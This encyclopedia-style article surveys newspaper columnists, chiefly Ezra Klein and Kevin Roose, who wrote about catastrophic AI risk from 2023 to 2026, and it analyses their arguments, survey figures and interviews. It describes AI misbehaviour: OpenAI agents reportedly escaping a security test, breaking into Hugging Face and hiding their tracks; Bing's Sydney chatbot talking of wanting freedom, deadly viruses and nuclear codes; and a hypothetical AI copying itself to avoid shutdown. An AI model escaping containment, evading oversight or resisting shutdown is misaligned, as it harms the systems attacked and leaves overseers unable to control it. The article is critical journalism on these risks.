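# Newspaper columnists who made catastrophic AI risk a recurring theme, 2023–2026

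## Columnists, editorial boards and the extinction argument

Between 2023 and 2026, a handful of newspaper columnists, most visibly at The New York Times, repeatedly asked whether advanced artificial intelligence could kill people in very large numbers or permanently escape human control. Researchers call such outcomes catastrophic AI risk, which includes extinction risk, the possibility that every human dies. An essay in Prospect, a British monthly, traces the worry back through the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) to Karel Čapek's 1920 play, in which factory-made workers wipe out humanity. The columnists brought it to people who read the paper for other news, such as tariffs and elections.

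Opinion columns are easy to mistake for a newspaper's own position, which appears only in its editorials. In October 2025, for example, the Times published *The A.I. Prompt That Could End the World* by Stephen Witt (2025), an outside contributor who had written a history of the chipmaker Nvidia. The label above the headline read "Guest Essay", and the Times itself had not reached that conclusion.

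### Who speaks for a newspaper

For most of the twentieth century, American publishers assured readers that a "wall" separated their news reporting from their opinion pages. Nieman Lab (2020) notes that this arrangement is rather American, and that readers elsewhere usually expect a paper to have a political point of view. The editorial board sits on the opinion side and is the only group that can commit the paper to a position. Lerner (2020), in *Journalists believe news and opinion are separate*, describes the usual procedure. Staff writers with their own fields of expertise draft editorials, the board (which usually includes the publisher) votes on them, and the paper prints them unsigned as its official opinion.

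The Times tells readers in a standing note, reproduced by Racket News, that its board is "separate from the newsroom". In 2025, Semafor reported that the paper was moving to fewer, more ambitious editorials and had offered several board members other jobs or a buyout. A columnist may therefore publish a dozen pieces on AI while the board publishes one or none, so a board's silence is weak evidence that it disagrees.

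Newspapers employ opinion columnists to write regular signed pieces that express only the columnist's own views. The Times traditionally rewarded reporters for good work on a beat by making them columnists, free to say what they thought, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Almost Persuaded* (2026). It now has more than a dozen columnists, who answer to Kathleen Kingsbury, the head of the Opinion section, and not to the newsroom's editors. After taking over in 2020, Kingsbury added layers of review and expanded the fact-checking team. At least one columnist, the economist Paul Krugman, publicly complained about the changes and left. Other newspapers may also syndicate columnists' work, as the Bush Center's *The Role of Opinion Journalism* notes, so a local daily can carry a Times columnist's fears about AI even if its own editorial board has never discussed the subject.

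A news-side columnist works in the newsroom, answers to news editors, and mixes reporting with a signed point of view. Kevin Roose was a technology columnist of this kind at The New York Times for nine years. The Spanish version of his last Times column, *El mundo está hablando de los peligros de la IA* (2026), includes what he calls his obligatory disclosure that the Times is suing OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity for copyright infringement, which the companies deny. Roose was writing about the dangers of OpenAI's products while his employer was suing the company, which is a reason to read him with some care but doesn't make his view the paper's. The newsroom and the opinion section "do not coordinate editorially", Kingsbury told Columbia Journalism Review, and their chains of command meet only at the publisher.

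Outsiders write the guest essays, about two dozen a week at the New York Times. Until 2021 the paper called them op-eds, because they once ran opposite the editorial page in print. Its guide for contributors, *New York Times Opinion Guest Essays*, says that these arguments often challenge the paper's newsroom, columnists and editorials, and are meant to. The Los Angeles Times' *Op-Ed, explained* says that op-eds do not reflect the opinion of the newspaper, its owners or its board. A paper's staff sometimes disagree with a guest essay publicly. When the New York Times published a piece by Louise Mensch about the Trump campaign and Russia, its national security reporter Charlie Savage posted that "the NYT newsroom disagrees", according to Columbia Journalism Review.

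Editors are still held responsible for what they choose to publish. In 2020 more than a thousand Times employees protested an op-ed in which Senator Tom Cotton called for troops to put down demonstrations. Kingsbury's predecessor, James Bennet, resigned within days, after admitting that he had not read the piece before it ran.

Journalists understand these distinctions better than readers do. Over two decades the Times' Opinion section grew from about 50 people to about 200, and its columnists now report from the field much as correspondents do. Online, the Times sets opinion headlines in a different typeface, which Columbia Journalism Review considers too subtle a cue for casual readers.

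### The argument as columnists met it

Programmers write ordinary software line by line and can look for the faulty line when it misbehaves, but engineers train a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. In the first stage, called pretraining, they run vast quantities of text through a network with billions of adjustable numbers, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers to improve the network's predictions. In later stages, they score the model's answers and adjust the numbers again to favour answers that score well. The engineers choose the data and the scoring, but the model's behaviour emerges from training, and they learn what it is mostly by testing.

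A model that does well in every test may have acquired the goal its makers intended or a different one that produces the same behaviour under test conditions, and test scores alone are not enough to tell which. Researchers call an AI system misaligned when it pursues goals its makers did not intend; alignment is the unsolved technical problem of preventing this. The American Conservative's *Will AI Kill Us All?* gives lay readers a deliberately crude example in which people tell a very powerful system to stop all war and it concludes that the foolproof method is to get rid of humans. The fault there lies in the order, but better-worded orders would not help if machines developed motivations that nobody gave them. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that this harder version of the problem could develop in a conversation with the writer Yascha Mounk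 for Persuasion.

AI developers cite competition as their reason for not pausing. In February 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, removed a pledge from its safety charter to halt development if it could not control the risks. According to an AFP report in The Korea Times, *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), the company argued that if it paused alone, less cautious rivals would dominate the industry and everyone would be less safe. Roose, who says he has interviewed hundreds of AI researchers and executives, found the same reasoning among many of them. They fear the technology but build it anyway, because they think somebody will and would rather do it themselves. Each company's choice may be defensible on its own, but the combined result is a race in which no company takes the time they all say they need.

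This problem could become catastrophic if AI systems overtake the people supervising them, as proponents of the argument expect. The usual mechanism is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human help until they produce a superintelligence, far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. The makers of a misaligned system of ordinary ability can switch it off, but a superintelligent system might foresee the attempt. It could also do harm without malice. *Will AI Kill Us All?* illustrates this with a comparison common in this literature, a construction crew that finds an ant hill on its building site and kicks it over. The best-known account of how this might happen is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors published in April 2025. In it, companies automate AI research and humans may lose control within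 a few years.

Some parts of the argument are more secure than others. Hardly anyone disputes that engineers train these systems instead of designing their behaviour. Testing can establish to some degree what a system will do, and better methods could improve it. Anthropic's own change of policy documents the competitive pressure. The arrival of superintelligence is a forecast, and much of the opposition focuses on it. In a Prospect essay, the science-policy scholar Jack Stilgoe warns that regulation built around a "future fantasy" overlooks where power lies today, and the essay itself treats artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system able to do almost all the cognitive work a human can) as an arbitrary collection of abilities.

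A columnist can accept nearly all of this and still expect something other than extinction. In *Изкуственият интелект може да ни направи по-богати от всякога*, the Bulgarian version of an October 2026 Times column, Ezra Klein thinks a gradual loss of control is both more likely and harder to avoid than a sudden takeover. In his account, which doesn't require the machines to turn on anyone, companies and governments hand over one decision after another, each time for a sensible reason, because those that refuse fall behind.

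### From ChatGPT to the Coxon resignation

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a much stronger model, GPT-4, the following March. ChatGPT almost immediately moved the fear of a machine takeover "from the movies into sober public discussions" (*The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, 2025).

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale technological risks, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter calling on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The laboratories did not pause, although the letter eventually drew more than 31,000 signatures by the institute's count, including those of Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI.

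A twenty-two-word statement published on 30 May 2023 put "the risk of extinction from AI" on a level with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Bengio, his fellow Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton, and the heads of two AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023), the statement was so short because the signatories did not agree on what the threat would look like or how to stop it. It is therefore good evidence that eminent people were worried, but it does little to support any particular account of how AI would kill people.

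The subject then faded. In March 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* said, "Collectively, we just stopped talking about the end of the world." The lull was over by the end of the summer.

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for much of the industry. *The Left Is Right About AI*, an opinion piece in The American Conservative, says hundreds of agents worked together on the attack and hid their tracks. It argues that, after this episode, agents going off-script and threatening digital systems is an established fact rather than speculation. The break-in was far less serious than human extinction, but it is a fair example of AI systems doing something their makers did not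 intend.

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and left the industry. He had worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he had considered more cautious. In a post on X, quoted at length in the Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, but he gave no probability.

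The number came from Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Hubinger replied that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Headlines tended to omit that he thought the risk from present models was low and was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, for which, he wrote, "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment". The estimate was his own, though the summary above The Korea Times's report attributed it to Anthropic. It is best read as the considered judgement of a well-placed man who stayed in his job, since it is not based on any measurement.

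Roose and his opponents both observed that the two posts contained almost nothing new. Roose attributed the posts' effect to timing, since they appeared days after new revelations about Hugging Face. The essay in Prospect blames the press for assuming that the people who make a technology know best where it leads.

### The columnists

Many columnists wrote one piece about AI and the end of the world, in 2023 or in the rush of September 2026, and then went back to their usual subjects. This section covers only those who returned to the theme, because a single column may just be a reaction to the week's news, while a series shows how a writer's position formed and sometimes changed. They include Thomas Friedman of The New York Times, Peggy Noonan of The Wall Street Journal, several columnists in Britain, and a few writers who repeatedly argued against the idea.

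Klein, Roose and Ross Douthat, who all wrote for the Times, also had podcasts on which they could question the people making the claims. Roose's *We need to talk about how good A.I. is getting* (2022) appeared before ChatGPT, and Klein's *This Changes Everything* followed in March 2023. Douthat, a conservative, heard the argument in its most detailed form in 2025, when he interviewed Kokotajlo on Interesting Times and introduced him as a "herald of the apocalypse". By the end of September 2026, only Klein of the three was still at the paper.

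| Columnist | Paper | Type | First substantial piece on AI risk | Position at the latest date found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ezra Klein | The New York Times | Opinion columnist | *This Changes Everything*, March 2023 | October 2026: a gradual loss of human control is likelier than a sudden takeover |
| Kevin Roose | The New York Times, until September 2026 | News-side columnist | *We need to talk about how good A.I. is getting*, 2022 | September 2026: more hopeful about a coordinated pause, doubtful that Trump or Congress will act |
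| Ross Douthat | The New York Times, until July 2026 | Opinion columnist | Interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, 2025 | 2025: the *AI 2027* scenario gave him two hours of "pretty dark thoughts", which he then set aside |

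## Ezra Klein's columns and interviews on AI risk

Ezra Klein moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2018 and regularly talked to the people building AI. In 2021 he joined the Opinion section of The New York Times from Vox, the explanatory news site he co-founded. He had heard the case for catastrophic AI risk first-hand before most of his readers had used a chatbot, but his column of 26 February 2023 is mostly about advertising.

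### Whom the machines serve

*The Imminent Danger of A.I. Is One We're Not Talking About* (2023) starts from a remark the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang made to Klein in a 2021 interview. Chiang thought that most fears of AI, and of new technology generally, were really fears of how capitalism would use it against people. Klein added that governments could also use AI for frightening ends, and in many cases already had.

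Roose had just published a two-hour conversation with the chatbot in Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Under the name Sydney, it had produced text about stealing nuclear codes and being in love with Roose. Klein found this less eerie than other people did. He reasoned that the program predicts text and that human beings have written countless stories about sinister machines, so when Roose asked about its "shadow self", it gave him roughly what he had asked for.

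The website Portside reprinted the whole column under a new headline, *Is Fear of AI Really Fear of Capitalism?* The column includes Klein's version of the paper clip maximizer, the standard illustration of misalignment. Someone tells a powerful AI to make paper clips, and it starts turning the world into paper clips, copying itself onto other computers because being switched off would interfere with production. Klein thought a more banal and perhaps more pressing alignment problem was whose interests the system would serve. Sydney had served Roose, who wanted a good story, at the expense of its owner, Microsoft. Klein expected Microsoft to fix that.

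Klein worried about what would happen once the companies had full control of their products, because the systems are expensive and shareholders want returns. Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, told him that chatbots were badly suited to search engines because they are trained to make up things that look like facts. Companies were adding them to search anyway because search advertising makes so much money. The writer Tim Hwang had argued that online advertisements mostly don't work. Klein was more afraid that they would start to, once a fluent chatbot with access to someone's personal data was working for whichever advertiser paid the most. Scammers, political campaigns and foreign governments could use the same tool.

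Klein said he would feel better about an AI assistant if he paid for it by the month. But he doubted that the market would favor such assistants, since services funded by advertising might collect so much more data that they would outcompete them even if they did harm. He therefore turned to regulation, pointing out that governments have made flying and food very safe. He warned, however, that a government that waits too long to regulate AI will face companies with enough money and users to resist it. He ended by revising Chiang's claim to say that most fears about capitalism are really fears about our inability to regulate it.

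Klein's argument about whose interests AI serves doesn't depend on a forecast about superintelligence, so it is easier to defend than most writing on AI risk. But it is little help when AI agents act in nobody's interests. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face three years later, they were not serving OpenAI, its customers or any advertiser.

### The argument of *This Changes Everything*

In *This Changes Everything*, published on 12 March, Klein (2023) turned to the question of control. The column moves loosely from Covid to cryptocurrency to occult texts, but it contains a five-step argument.

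Klein first argues that AI is improving so fast that people can no longer assume the world in ten or twenty years will resemble today's. He cites Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI to found the Alignment Research Center. Christiano thought people badly overestimated how long AI would take to go from having a "large impact on the world" to making the world unrecognisable. He expected it to take years rather than decades, and saw a real chance of months. Klein compares the moment to the early weeks of Covid, when lockdowns were plainly coming but anyone who told their family to stock up on toilet paper sounded mad.

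Second, nobody understands the systems in detail. Engineers can describe in general terms what a language model does, but a printout of every step between a question and its answer would list billions of arithmetic operations, and reading them would not explain the answer.

The third and fourth steps are that the people building AI think a disaster is possible, which Klein supports with a survey, and that they carry on regardless. He often asked them why. When he pressed them, he writes, many answered from something like the AI's point of view, saying they felt a responsibility to bring a new form of intelligence into the world. He borrows Douthat's image of programmers casting a summoning spell without knowing what will come through.

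The last step in the argument is competition. Technology companies are racing one another, as are the United States and China, and anyone who stops will fall behind. Klein quotes the AI safety researcher Katja Grace, who mocked colleagues for thinking they could build a god-machine but calling it delusional to think they could coordinate enough people to slow down. He concludes that humanity must either adapt much faster or make "a collective, enforceable decision" to slow the technology, and warns that even doing both may not be enough.

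Klein anticipates the objection that the people building AI are simply nuts, as people close to cryptocurrency had seemed to be. He answers that crypto always promised an unlikely future while looking for a use in the present, whereas AI already had uses anyone could inspect. For instance, a DeepMind system had predicted the structures of tens of thousands of proteins. This is a good reply to the charge that AI is a fad, but it does not show that the builders are right about catastrophe, since people can make a useful technology and still misjudge where it leads.

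The argument has a gap after its second step, because people control many things whose inner workings they do not understand. Doctors used anaesthetics safely for generations without knowing how the drugs worked, because they could observe the effects on patients. Klein can get from "nobody understands it" to "nobody can control it" only by adding the premise that testing will miss the behaviour that matters. AI safety researchers make that claim, but it isn't in the column. His account of the builders' motives is carefully qualified ("not all, but enough"), but readers cannot check it because it rests on private conversations with people he does not name.

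Competition is a better-supported link between the two columns. Klein wrote in February that it was pushing companies towards manipulative advertising, and in March that it was pushing them towards systems they feared they could not steer. He had changed his mind about how bad the result might be, but his view of the cause had changed little.

### The ten per cent figure

The column cites a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, which asked AI experts for the probability that "human inability to control future advanced A.I. systems" would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. The median answer was 10 per cent. Klein found this hard to fathom, and asked his readers whether they would work on a technology they thought had a 10 per cent chance of wiping out humanity.

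Klein presents the whole figure as a probability of death, but the experts had answered a broader question. It also covered severe and permanent disempowerment, which includes futures in which everybody lives but no longer has a say in anything important. Someone who thought extinction very unlikely and that kind of disempowerment fairly likely could have answered 10 per cent.

The question covered only disasters caused by losing control of AI, so it left out a government or a terrorist using an obedient AI to make a weapon. A respondent's estimate of the risk from all kinds of AI catastrophe should therefore be at least as high as the figure they gave here.

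The survey question also set no date. Hubinger's September 2026 estimate was also about 10 per cent, but it was for the death of all humans within a decade, so a person could accept the survey's figure and still think Hubinger's absurd.

A median of 10 per cent means that half of the respondents answered 10 per cent or less and half answered 10 per cent or more. The profession might broadly agree, or it might be split between people who wrote zero and people who wrote 50. Klein doesn't say how widely the answers varied, how many experts replied or how many ignored the request. If worried researchers were more likely to reply than less worried ones, the median would be too high.

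The survey is nearly good enough for Klein's purpose. His argument requires only that many people in the field take disaster seriously, and a median of 10 per cent would be hard to explain if they didn't. But the survey is poor evidence of how likely disaster is. The respondents had no past cases of superintelligence to work from, and knowing how to train a neural network does not make anyone a good forecaster of what societies will do with it.

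### Spring 2023

Nine days after the column, the Times published *A.I. is about to get much weirder. Here's what to watch for* (2023), Klein's interview with Kelsey Piper, a senior writer at Vox who had been covering advanced AI for longer than most journalists. OpenAI had released GPT-4 the week before. According to the episode notes for The Ezra Klein Show's *Freaked Out?*, GPT-4 could pass the bar exam at about the 90th percentile, while its predecessor had scored at about the 10th.

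Klein and Piper discussed whether an AI system has coherent goals, and whether it matters if it doesn't. The paper clip story assumes a machine that consistently pursues one goal. A system with no stable aim would be a less frightening opponent, though it could still do great damage if people gave it control of something important.

They also discussed whether the disasters ahead would be small enough to learn from or "truly catastrophic". Aviation became safe, as Klein had observed in February, largely because investigators studied crashes and the industry changed its practice after them. The same method will work for AI if the early failures are survivable and resemble the later ones. But if there is no recovering from the first serious failure, regulators have to write the rules before they have that evidence. Piper was more optimistic than she had been a year earlier that regulators could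 keep up.

In April 2023 Klein gave a whole episode, *Why A.I. Might Not Take Your Job or Supercharge the Economy*, to listeners' questions, most of which were about AI. The New York Times' description of the episode helps qualify his March column, in which he had told readers about the 10 per cent less than a month earlier. According to the description, he was less worried about rogue AI systems than about the incentives of the companies and countries developing them, and he wanted a "public vision" for what AI should be for. He had mixed feelings about the pause that the Future of Life Institute's letter had called for two weeks earlier, and he doubted that AI would send productivity soaring.

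His column that month, *The Surprising Thing A.I. Engineers Will Tell You if You Let Them*, was about regulation. One question he raised was whether people should be able to opt out of AI systems, and when opting out stops being a real choice. A person may in theory refuse to use banks, vehicles or the internet, but only by withdrawing from society. Opting out is easier with a chatbot, which anyone can close, than with an automated system that a bank or a court uses to make decisions about people who never asked for it. Klein also told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that runs a podcast, that people worried about AI should have proposals ready for when a crisis made politicians want them.

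### From chatbots to AGI

For a long time Klein wrote about AI as something other people used. The German newsletter post *Ezra Klein und sein KI-Moment* (asator) quotes the column in which that changed, written after OpenAI released o1, a model that works through intermediate steps before answering. Klein says that for years AI had been no use to him in his daily work, and compares it to an intern who needs supervising when the boss wants ideas. Within about six months the models had improved enough for him to use them as routinely as a search engine. In 2023 he had asked readers to imagine where AI's improvement would lead, and he could now describe some of that improvement from his own experience.

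His sources were changing too. By March 2025, when he interviewed Ben Buchanan, who had advised the Biden White House on AI, "person after person" had been telling him that AGI was close. Critics later attacked the interview for taking the industry's word for this. Even sincere informants who work in the same few companies and agencies read the same test results and talk to one another, so twenty matching forecasts may amount to two or three independent judgements. The interview nevertheless shifted Klein's focus from what AI might eventually do to whether the government was ready for it.

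In October 2025 Klein interviewed Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about AI for longer than almost anyone and had just co-written *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky argued that superintelligence would kill everyone and explained why he regarded alignment as unsolved. Holo's *Early AI Doomer Eliezer Yudkowsky Is Still Sounding the Alarm* (2025) instead highlighted his remark that AI companies were spending $500 billion on data centres to sell employers subscriptions at $2,000 a month, not to sell the public subscriptions at $20 a month.

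This is close to what Klein argued in February 2023, and it exposes a weakness in the remedy he preferred then. He had hoped that charging a monthly fee would align a chatbot with its user's interests. But if the subscriber is an employer and the product does the staff's work, the fee only ensures that the product serves the employer. It also gives AI companies a strong reason to build agents that can work for long periods without supervision, which are the systems alignment researchers find hardest to control.

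### Jensen Huang and the engineering answer

Klein's sharpest disagreement was with Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. They met at Nvidia's headquarters in Santa Clara, California, and the Times published the episode on 23 September 2026, two months after the Hugging Face break-in and two weeks after Coxon's resignation. Klein repeatedly raised the AI companies' own warnings with Huang, who sells those companies their chips and doesn't share their fears.

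Huang thought the break-in had revealed two engineering problems. *'Don't ship the product'* (Dina, 2026) reports that he called the first containment, meaning that testers must properly isolate the agents they test. The second was alignment, which he described as telling the software which ways of reaching its objective are off limits.

Klein asked what should happen if a laboratory does not know how to do that. Huang replied that it shouldn't release the product. Klein pointed out that OpenAI had not released the agents in question; they had escaped during a test. Huang then said the laboratory should find the root cause and improve its process. If a laboratory said that it could not contain its experiments at all, he said, "the answer is that we have to shut the labs down". He promised to shut down his own company too if it ever got out of control.

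Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the AI newsletter thezvi, attributes this large shift in Huang's position to his work as a chipmaker. Because a chip has to work every time, Mowshowitz argues, Huang treats safety as an engineering problem and expects the laboratories to solve it, but if they can't, he "suddenly" becomes a safety hawk. Huang and the people he calls alarmists disagree more about whether anyone is building an uncontrollable AI than about what to do with one. Huang doesn't identify anyone with the authority to decide that a laboratory has lost control and the power to close it over its owners' objections.

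According to Dina, Klein challenged Huang on that gap by citing a letter signed by more than 1,300 employees of AI laboratories. They wrote that competition put each company under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Huang rejected this, saying that nobody was forcing the laboratories to release untested products. He added that he had not seen chief executives want exemptions from competition and liability rules in order to slow down before. He compared the laboratories to a carmaker that knows its next model is unsafe and has the power and the duty to hold it back.

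The comparison is reasonable for ordinary harms. Carmakers compete fiercely and still recall cars, partly because injured drivers sue them. But liability deters a company only if somebody is left to sue and the company could plausibly pay, and neither condition holds for the disasters the employees had in mind. Liability also works badly for accidents inside the laboratory, where a company can do damage without selling anything.

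Huang did support some of the letter's demands, including outside safety auditors. He said Nvidia puts about 80 per cent of its effort into verification (checking that a design works) and 20 per cent into design, while most AI laboratories put 80 per cent into making their systems more capable. He expected them to reverse the ratio, and thought the computing power they spend on evaluation could grow tenfold. Huang has an interest in this advice, since Nvidia would presumably sell them much of that computing power. That doesn't make the advice bad, and a shift of that size would answer some of the employees' concerns.

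Klein then brought up ten per cent again, this time as Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of the chance that AI destroys society. Huang called the estimate irresponsible and said it had no basis in science or research. Klein took him to mean that a scientist's opinion is not science just because a scientist holds it. This is a fair criticism of the number, and it applies to the 2022 survey as well. In support, Huang recalled that Hinton had once advised people to stop training radiologists because AI would soon outperform them, and noted that the profession still exists. That failed forecast is a reason to trust Hinton's next one less, but it doesn't show what the right probability is, and Huang did not offer one.

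Huang was just as impatient with the way Klein described the technology. When Klein spoke of relentless agents, Huang objected that persistence implies willpower, while AI runs on electrical power. He added that programmers have talked for decades about spawning and killing processes without thinking the processes were alive. Recursive self-improvement also seemed familiar to him, since engineers have always used computers to design better computers. He agreed that the loop was getting faster, but thought companies would still insist on testing each version before releasing it.

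He has a point about the vocabulary, and Klein had made much the same one about Sydney in 2023, but it does not remove the reason for worry. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did not need willpower, only an objective and a way around the barriers. Until now, engineers have read and approved each new AI design before building it. People who fear self-improvement expect AI systems to take over that work too, and a release procedure offers little protection if the systems running the checks are the ones being tested.

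Klein ended the exchange still unwilling to trust the AI labs to police themselves. On his podcast, in or shortly before that September, he explained why in plainer terms than he had used in 2023. He argued that physical infrastructure now depends on code, that AI systems act directly on code, and that "right now, the AIs are not acting reliably", as quoted in The American Conservative. A senior editor there, who usually attacks Klein, wrote that he was right. This argument draws its evidence from an incident that had already happened, while the argument of *This Changes Everything* relied on estimates of extinction risk and guesses about what AI developers secretly believe.

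### The button

Klein's most recent column on the subject appeared on 18 October 2026. *Would I Press the AI Button?* (Fondacaro, 2026) gives its English headline as "Would You Press This Button?" Klein describes a button that would make China so much more advanced than the United States that Americans could barely follow what was happening in science, business or world affairs. In return, Americans would get new medicines, cheap energy, more wealth than they have ever had, and perhaps no need to work, but they could never take back the control they gave up. Klein argues that the AI companies' hopes for the future have the same form, with AI in China's place.

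This approach differs from that of his earlier columns. Silicon Valley people talk about p(doom), their estimate of the probability that AI destroys humanity. Klein wanted to examine what he called p(utopia), the future in which the technology does what its investors hope. He found one moment on *The Daily Show* odd. Coxon had come to warn that AI could kill everyone, but when the host, Jon Stewart, made fun of the utopia that AI companies promise, Coxon interrupted to say that he believed in it. Coxon expected no jobs at all, with the proceeds of a fully automated economy shared among humans. Klein doubts that jobs will disappear, because people are very good at finding things to do, and no farmer of the past could have imagined making podcasts full-time. He finds it much easier to imagine people losing control and understanding.

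Klein's best example involves his father, a retired mathematician who studied how electrons move through disordered crystals. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had published more than 700 manuscripts offering solutions to almost 400 hard mathematical problems. In one afternoon, its systems solved two problems central to his father's field that nobody had known how to approach. His father wrote to him that it was the end of mathematics as they knew it, and that for the first time he was glad to be retired. Klein also describes a test in which physicists gave AI systems 50 unpublished problems, each about a day's work for a specialist. The best system solved 98 per cent of them for less than $3 each. The physicists had first given it a lower score, but then found that some of the mistakes were their own.

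These results show machines overtaking experts at solving problems, but not yet the loss of understanding that Klein fears. The physicists chose the questions, and when the system contradicted their answers, they understood the disagreement well enough to see that the system was right. Klein extrapolates to a future in which AI systems use their solutions to pose new problems for other systems to solve, and this continues for years until no person can follow the mathematics and everyone relies on the inventions it produces.

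The political half of the column describes a gradual loss of control, which Klein considers likelier than a revolt. Armies hand battlefield decisions to AI because it makes them faster and deadlier, and laboratories let it design the next model to stay ahead of their rivals. Ordinary users hand over control too. Muse, a digital assistant from Meta, had been at the top of Apple's app charts for weeks. Klein considers its underlying model fairly simple and attributes its usefulness to the access people give it to their email, calendars and bank accounts. According to an undated, machine-made transcript on StationLM, he said such a process could put "huge swaths of our society" beyond human control in 20 to 40 years or less. In the same conversation he called alignment "first and foremost markets and geopolitics and corporations", which is nearly his position of February 2023.

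By Fondacaro's account, Klein ends with the political theorist Francis Fukuyama, who holds that people want recognition and struggle as well as comfort. AI "promises inferiority as a condition of prosperity", Klein writes, and he seems inclined not to press the button. Fondacaro replies that this is how AI looks to people at the top. He accepts that a mathematician loses something when a machine finishes their life's work in an afternoon, but says most people have never worked at the edge of human knowledge and already depend on others who understand things they don't. He thinks the institutions and markets into which AI arrives matter more.

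Klein anticipated part of this objection. He admits that he never understood his father's mathematics either, and asks what difference it makes if the mathematician is a machine. He answers that human control depends on human understanding, so a world whose frontier belongs to algorithms seems fundamentally different to him. He made the same connection in *This Changes Everything*, and it still needs more argument than he gives it. Voters have some control over central banks without understanding monetary policy, because some humans do understand it, disagree about it in public and can lose their jobs over it. The stronger version of Klein's case is that if no human understood it, voters would have to rely on the AI systems themselves to explain what had gone wrong.

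Huang's remedy would also be least useful in the future Klein now thinks most likely, because every product in that future works. Refusing to release a product or closing a laboratory requires somebody to see that the system has failed.

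## Kevin Roose and the belief that AGI is near

A working product also prompted Kevin Roose's first substantial column on AI risk. In August 2022 OpenAI let him try DALL-E 2, an app that turns written descriptions into pictures, and he spent hours generating pictures of things like a suburban house shaped like a croissant. Four years later he was telling interviewers that AGI, as he defined it, already existed. He wrote about much of this change in the first person, so readers can see what changed his mind and judge how strong his reasons were.

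In *We Need to Talk About How Good A.I. Is Getting*, Roose argued that AI had gone from poor to useful at several tasks within a few years, and that the public needed to pay closer attention. A descendant of DeepMind's Go-playing program had predicted the structures of nearly all 200 million proteins known to science. Roose had used GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that predates ChatGPT, to write a book review for the Times, and he doubted his editors would have suspected anything if he hadn't warned them.

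The column's one numerical forecast came from Ajeya Cotra, who studied AI risk at the funder Open Philanthropy. In 2020 she had estimated a 15 per cent chance of "transformational A.I." by 2036, meaning AI good enough to change the economy and society on the scale of eliminating most white-collar knowledge jobs. By 2022 she had raised her estimate to 35 per cent because of the progress of systems like GPT-3.

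Roose told readers he wasn't asking them to take a side. He wanted politicians to learn how the systems worked, and said this didn't mean stoking fears of an apocalypse. He wanted companies to describe their models without playing down the dangers. If they refused, he wrote, their engineers should go around their bosses and talk to policymakers and journalists, which is close to what Coxon did in 2026. He also said journalists had to stop explaining AI with Skynet and HAL 9000, the murderous computers of *The Terminator* and *2001*. He admitted he had done this himself and promised to write "without resorting to hyperbole or Hollywood tropes".

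Dave Karpf, who writes a sceptical newsletter about technology, replied the same day that talk about AI had become a little excessive. But he granted that the AI companies, unlike promoters of the metaverse, had real achievements. He and Roose disagreed more about how excited to be than about the facts.

### Two hours with Sydney

On the evening of 14 February 2023, Roose talked to the chatbot that Microsoft had built into Bing using OpenAI's technology. He had recently named Bing his new favourite search engine. Two days later, in *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (Roose, 2023), he took back the recommendation and wrote that the chatbot was not ready for human contact.

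The Times also published the transcript, which shows how he got there. Early on he asked about the chatbot's rules, and it answered that it was happy with them and would not change any. He asked what stressed it and what harmful requests it had received. He then brought up Carl Jung's "shadow self", the part of a person that holds what they repress. The chatbot first answered that it didn't think it had anything to repress, though perhaps it did have a shadow self. Roose asked it to tap into that self and be "as unfiltered as possible". The lines about being tired of its rules and wanting to be free, powerful and alive came only after that request, and the chatbot prefaced them by saying this was just an experiment. When Roose kept asking, it listed engineering a deadly virus and obtaining nuclear access codes, and a Microsoft filter apparently deleted the message.

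Klein's view that Roose got roughly what he had asked for fits this part of the evening well, but it fits the second hour less well. The chatbot said its name was Sydney, declared that it was in love with him, and kept returning to the subject despite his attempts to change it. It contradicted him when he wrote that he was happily married. When he asked for help buying a rake, it gave sensible advice and then returned to the subject of love.

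A language model can do this without having any desires, because it generates each reply as a likely continuation of the whole conversation, including its own earlier replies. After a page of infatuation, more infatuation is likely. Roose guessed along similar lines that the model might have been drawing on science fiction in which an AI seduces a human, or that his questions might have set the tone. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose he didn't know the reason but thought the length of the conversation might have contributed. He said the company might experiment with limiting conversation length.

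The conversation is mixed evidence of misalignment. Microsoft clearly did not intend its search engine to disparage a user's marriage, and Scott said that nobody could have discovered such things in the laboratory. That supports the claim that companies learn what their models do largely by trying them out. But misalignment, strictly speaking, concerns goals, and text about wanting things does not establish that the program had any. As Roose told his readers, the program also could not act on what it wrote, including its talk of hacking computers.

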